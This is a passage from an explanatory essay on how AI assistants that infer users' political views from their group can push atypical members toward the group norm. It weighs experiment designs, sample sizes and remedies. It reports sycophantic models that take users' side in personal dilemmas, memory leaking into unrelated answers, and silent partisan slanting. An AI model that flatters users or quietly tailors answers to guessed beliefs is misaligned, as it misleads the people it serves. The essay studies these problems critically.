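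The researchers then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models. Small initial differences between the models grew, and the models' final positions correlated strongly with their initial ones (0.97). When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users, the models hardly separated. The spiral also didn't start when users cared little about political fit or when developers held the models close to a common baseline. Nobody has shown that real users would notice the differences this training produces and switch models because of them. The loop can also occur without anyone changing their mind, so the simulation is evidence about what models learn from groups, not about whether the models' answers make people more typical of their group.

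Acemoglu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about separate systems. In their model, people always learn better with several AIs that each learn from people who know a particular topic than with no AI, and replacing those AIs with one general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. The two results are compatible because a local newspaper's readers may know more than others about their town, whereas Republicans don't know more than others about whether executions are right.

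In a small test by Törnberg and colleagues, pooling everyone's feedback cut the share of answers that differed between models from 31.9% to 3.8%. But a model may still answer different users differently. In another exploratory test, the team trained single models on equal amounts of feedback from both parties, with each user's party stated. Telling Mistral that the user was a Democrat instead of a Republican then changed 19–24% of its answers, compared with 3–4% for Qwen. A company could therefore pool its feedback, find no political gap between its models, and still give Ellen and Marcus different answers about the death penalty.

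## How can the effect be measured and reduced?

To test the whole chain, researchers would have to start before the assistant has any information about its users. They could survey each participant on 40 questions, some about familiar issues such as the death penalty and others about obscure ones such as a sentencing bill, and then randomly assign participants to three groups. The first group's assistant would get a true profile with all 40 answers. The second group's would get five answers and infer the other 35. The third group's would get no profile.

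Participants would use the assistant for eight weeks, then retake the survey immediately and again a month later to show how much of any change lasts. The main outcome would be how far atypical members moved toward their group's norm on the 35 questions whose answers an imputing system has to infer.

If people like Ellen moved toward their group's norm with an imputed profile but not with a true one or none, the guesses would be the likely cause. If they moved just as far with a true profile, the assistant might be basing its answers on their party rather than on what they had said about the question. If people in all three groups moved toward the same position, the model's default slant or the news would be a better explanation.

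The researchers should also save the profiles and the assistant's answers, because a result of zero could mean that the system guessed well, that the model ignored the profile, or that users ignored the answers. To test re-reading, they could give half of the imputed group a fixed profile and the other half a refreshed one, then compare each refreshed profile with the first and last surveys. If a profile moves closer to the last survey but not to the first, it has improved because the user changed. The group without profiles would show how many people change anyway.

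Unlike the Lund researchers, experimenters would not have to plant false answers, because an ordinary assistant might use the imputed profile. But participants would have to let the experimenters read weeks of their conversations, and people who agree to that may not be typical users.

### How many people it would take

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

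where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. For d = 0.05, each group needs about 6,300 people, or 18,900 in all. Detecting the 0.034 that eight weeks of hidden argument produced would take about 13,600 per group.

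All of these people have to be atypical on the question. Only 15% of Republicans oppose the death penalty, so finding 6,300 of them for each group would mean recruiting 42,000 Republicans per group. Using all 35 guessed questions would require far fewer people. If 84% of members match the norm on each question, the average participant is atypical on about six. Averaging a person's movement over those six questions cancels much of the random change in their answers. If the random changes have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the variance falls to a quarter, and about 1,600 people per group would be enough.

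That saving disappears if participants never mention the topics. Suppose an assistant shifts people by 0.05 standard deviations when they ask about an issue, but only one in five does so within eight weeks. The average effect is then 0.01. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, the sample has to be 25 times as large, or about 157,000 people per group without the averaging. Researchers could ask participants to raise certain topics each week, but this would make their use of the assistant less natural.

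Some participants will also drop out. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, lost 18% of their participants between an experiment and a follow-up at least four weeks later. At that rate, 7,700 people would have to start for 6,300 to finish. Researchers have run larger studies of AI persuasion, including one with 76,977 people, but each participant had only one conversation. A company studying its own users could reach these numbers much more easily than a university could.

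### Results that would mislead

The variance within each group is a better measure of the effect than the group average, because a pull toward the norm from both sides leaves the average unchanged. In the earlier example, a shift of about 5% toward the imputed views removed about 8% of that variance. Noise in people's answers would hide part of this fall, but with 6,300 ordinary members in each arm, the measured fall should still be more than twice its standard error if views follow a bell curve.

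User satisfaction is a misleading measure, because it may rise as the problem grows. Most users are typical of their group on most questions and may like answers that fit them. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study in which 11 models took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. A good remedy can also lower satisfaction. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less satisfied with conversations that defied their expectations about the parties, although those discussions did as well or better on objective measures.

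Atypical members who are followed over time will also seem to become more typical because of regression to the mean, which has nothing to do with AI. An extreme answer is partly due to chance, and the chance part seldom repeats. If answers to the same question on two occasions have a correlation of 0.7, people who are two standard deviations from the average the first time will be only 1.4 away the second time, on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. This false movement of 0.6 standard deviations is twelve times the effect the experiment is designed to detect.

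If a company compared its users' answers before and after a year with its assistant, it would find that users whose answers were unusual for their group had moved closer to the group's norm. Regression to the mean would produce this change even if the assistant had no influence. A control group would regress by the same amount, so researchers can subtract that amount from the change they measure in users.

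### Ask, or leave a blank

One remedy is to ask users about the values for which the system's guesses are most uncertain. In the earlier example, five general answers about crime left an error variance of 0.86 in the guess about executions. Five more such answers would lower it only to 0.82, but one direct question about executions would lower it to 0.19, if the noise in the answer has a variance of 0.25. The best time to ask Ellen is probably when she first brings up the ballot measure.

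Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which question to ask, though. On a yes-or-no question, uncertainty is greatest when a group is evenly divided (a variance of 0.25) and much lower when 84% agree (0.13). A system that always asked about the most uncertain value would ask Ellen about divisive issues first and might never reach the death penalty. The system should also consider how much a wrong guess would change its answer.

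Answering each question takes the user some effort, and in Castro and colleagues' model, many people with mildly unusual preferences accept the default instead of explaining themselves. Asking can also replace one slant with another, since a sycophantic assistant may then give Ellen only the arguments on her side.

The system could instead leave a value blank if it has not asked the user about it. Ellen's question about executions should then get the same answer a stranger would get. This protects her, but typical members lose an answer fitted to a correct guess about them. They lose little on a disputed political question, since someone who supports the death penalty can also benefit from a balanced answer. They lose more when the guess is about a practical matter, such as whether a person asking about back pain has medical training.

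A blank entry also doesn't stop a model from guessing as it writes. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for "cross-domain leakage," or bringing stored memories into answers where they don't belong. The median model failed on 53% of the test cases. Ellen's stored view on abortion might leak into an answer about executions in the same way. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to push models toward "no information" about a user, but this made the models rely more on stereotypes, so it is easier to delete a guess from a profile than from inside a model.

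### Use less of the profile

Designers could drop demographic labels and rely on what users say in conversation, but the evidence for this remedy is weak. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group centres when it had chats instead of labels, but they did not come closer to the respondents' own views. Conversations also contain clues to a user's group, so removing "Republican" from Ellen's profile may change little. The remedy helps most when users talk about the issue itself, because the system then no longer has to guess their views.

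A stricter limit would allow personalisation only for tone and practical needs, such as short answers, simple words or a nut allergy. People may still get much of what they like about personalisation. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMail*, built an email assistant that lets people specify the tone they want, their relationship with the recipient and other features of the situation, and reuse what worked before. In a test, 16 participants rated its drafts 5.81 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for drafts from standard chatbot interfaces, and reuse cut the setup time for later emails by 58.5%.

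The better interface probably accounts for part of that gain, and 16 people is a small sample. The test also didn't measure anyone's views, so it shows that a profile without political values can be useful, not that it is harmless. PersonaMail's options include demographics, which a model could use to infer politics.

The main drawback is for users who want advice that takes their values into account. Ellen's faith may matter a great deal to her when she asks whether to move her mother into a care home, but she would have to mention it each time. She might accept that to have an assistant that doesn't assume anything else about her.

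### Let users correct the guesses

An editable profile could list what Ellen said separately from what the system inferred, so that "supports the death penalty" appears as a guess with a button to change it. This would remove the most dangerous feature of the Lund experiments, which was that people mistook false answers for their own. Participants in *AI and My Values* often rejected inferences that rested on poor evidence.

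But showing people a guess can also influence them. One participant in that study replaced his own rating with the AI's, and people in Lund corrected only about half of the reversed answers. A safer design would ask Ellen for her view on executions before showing her the guess, so that she had her own answer to compare with it. The profile page also helps only people who open it. Users with half-formed views may be influenced most by a label, and they have the least reason to think that an entry is wrong.

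The system could also keep each user's original answers as an anchor. The earlier calculation showed that a refreshed profile can draw a user all the way to the group norm, because each new set of answers replaces the old one. Suppose the system keeps her first five answers permanently and replaces only the later five. Her profile then places her, on average, at

(5 × original position + 5 × current position) / (5 + 5 + 4)

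where positions are distances from the group norm and the 4 is the pull of the group average. If she follows the profile until the two agree, she ends up at 5/9, or 56%, of her original distance from the norm. This is where a fixed profile would leave her, although the system is still learning from her new answers.

An anchor can hold back someone who has changed her mind for good reasons, which is the lock-in that worries Tomašev and colleagues. The system could avoid this by showing her the old answer and asking whether it is still true. An anchor also protects only the values the user stated at the start. Ellen said nothing directly about executions in her first five answers, so there is no original answer to keep.

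### Answer without memory

Many assistants already let users turn memory off, and the Princeton audits used this setting to measure how far memory moved ChatGPT's answers toward the user's party. A button under each political answer could show what the assistant would have written without memory. Ellen could then see that, without memory, her answer would have opened with wrongful convictions instead of victims' families.

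Designers can also reduce personalisation without turning it off. *Context Steering* describes a method that runs the same model with and without information about the user and compares how likely each possible next word is. The designer can multiply that difference by a number before adding it to the scores from the run without the information. Multiplying by 0 removes the influence of the user's information, 1 gives the ordinary personalised answer, and 0.5 gives something in between. The method needs two runs of the model for every answer, and the same number applies to everything in the profile, so reducing it might cause Ellen to lose her preferred tone along with the slant toward her group's norms.

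No setting guarantees a neutral answer, since a model without memory still has its default slant.

### A warning before the conversation

Warning users is easier than changing the system. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot about politics, some participants read a short text saying that language models can sound confident, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may stress one side of an issue. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the other.

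The warning cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). It did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. Some participants in the Grok experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this did not detectably reduce the change any further.

The chatbots argued against each participant's view, except for people near the middle of the scale, so most participants were in Ellen's position. This also means that regression to the mean exaggerated the change in both groups, as Orchinik and Rand recognise. Comparing people who saw the warning with people who didn't is still fair, but the true protection may be greater than 48.1%, because a warning can't prevent the part of the change caused by regression.

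It is harder to say how much a warning would help Ellen. The chatbots had instructions to persuade, so the warning described them accurately, and participants read it just before a conversation about one issue. Ellen's assistant has no such instructions, and she might see the warning only once, when she installs it. Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions right after the conversation. In the co-writing experiments, warnings about a biased writing assistant made no difference, so warnings may work better when people are weighing an argument than when they are writing with an assistant.

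A more relevant notice for Ellen, shown next to the answer, would be "This answer assumes that you share the views of most conservatives." Nobody has tested such a notice, and it could end up labelling the people it was meant to protect.

### Showing that groups disagree

An assistant could also weaken the link between a party and its usual opinions. Kim and colleagues had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot about an issue each participant chose. The chatbot played a supporter of the participant's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

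The two surprising combinations had the clearest effects. Compared with people who talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, those who talked to a chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with them showed an 11% smaller gap between their warmth toward the two parties. They also showed a 19% smaller gap between how far they thought each party was from their own position. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced these gaps by 7% and 9%. Participants' own positions on the issue did not detectably change in any condition.

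A Republican chatbot that disagrees with a Republican fairly closely resembles Ellen's assistant when it defends executions to her. In the experiment, people didn't move toward such a chatbot's position. They felt less warm toward their own party and further from its members on the issue. Only that sense of distance was still detectable a month later. This offers some reassurance that a wrong guess may not make Ellen more typical of conservatives, though it might make her feel less at home among them. But the participants had chosen issues that mattered to them and had written out their positions beforehand. People with no settled view of a sentencing bill might react differently.

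The experiment is only suggestive evidence for a remedy. Kim and colleagues used AI to study how people react to surprises, and don't propose it as a way to deliver them. An honest assistant also can't pose as a Republican, but it could tell users that 15% of Republicans oppose the death penalty and explain their reasons. That might help Ellen see that her view is compatible with her party, and it would show typical members that people like her exist. Most of the effects had faded within a month, so the assistant would probably have to do this routinely.

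### What developers have promised

OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026, and it now addresses this kind of tailoring. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes an example in which a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" later asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of federal agencies. The good answer gives the arguments of supporters and critics, while the bad one opens by saying that the court's conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

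OpenAI's Model Spec also includes several of the remedies above. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should separate what a user said from what it inferred, and should not use context "merely because it is available." When something is unclear or sensitive, it should ask or state its assumption. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

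OpenAI wants its models to take some account of users' values. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a priority that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. The model may also suggest what the user might think on reflection, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. By these standards, Ellen's assistant would be at fault for treating its guess about her view of executions as fact and for not telling her that it had guessed.

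OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that the first Princeton audit, which began two days after the update, found a small tilt toward the user's party. Because there was no audit before the update, nobody can tell whether the new rules changed anything.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Outsiders can more easily check a rule about silent political slant, because they can ask a model the same question with and without stating the user's party and compare the answers. A model trained to care about users'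 judgment might do better in situations that no rule covers, but outsiders would find it harder to agree on what counts as a failure. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always match the document's description.

Clear rules help least in the hardest cases. thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult choices. The example of the committed Democrat has this weakness because its bad answer is openly partisan. A harder example would use Ellen's question about the death penalty, with a bad answer in which every sentence is accurate and the slant comes only from the order of the sentences.
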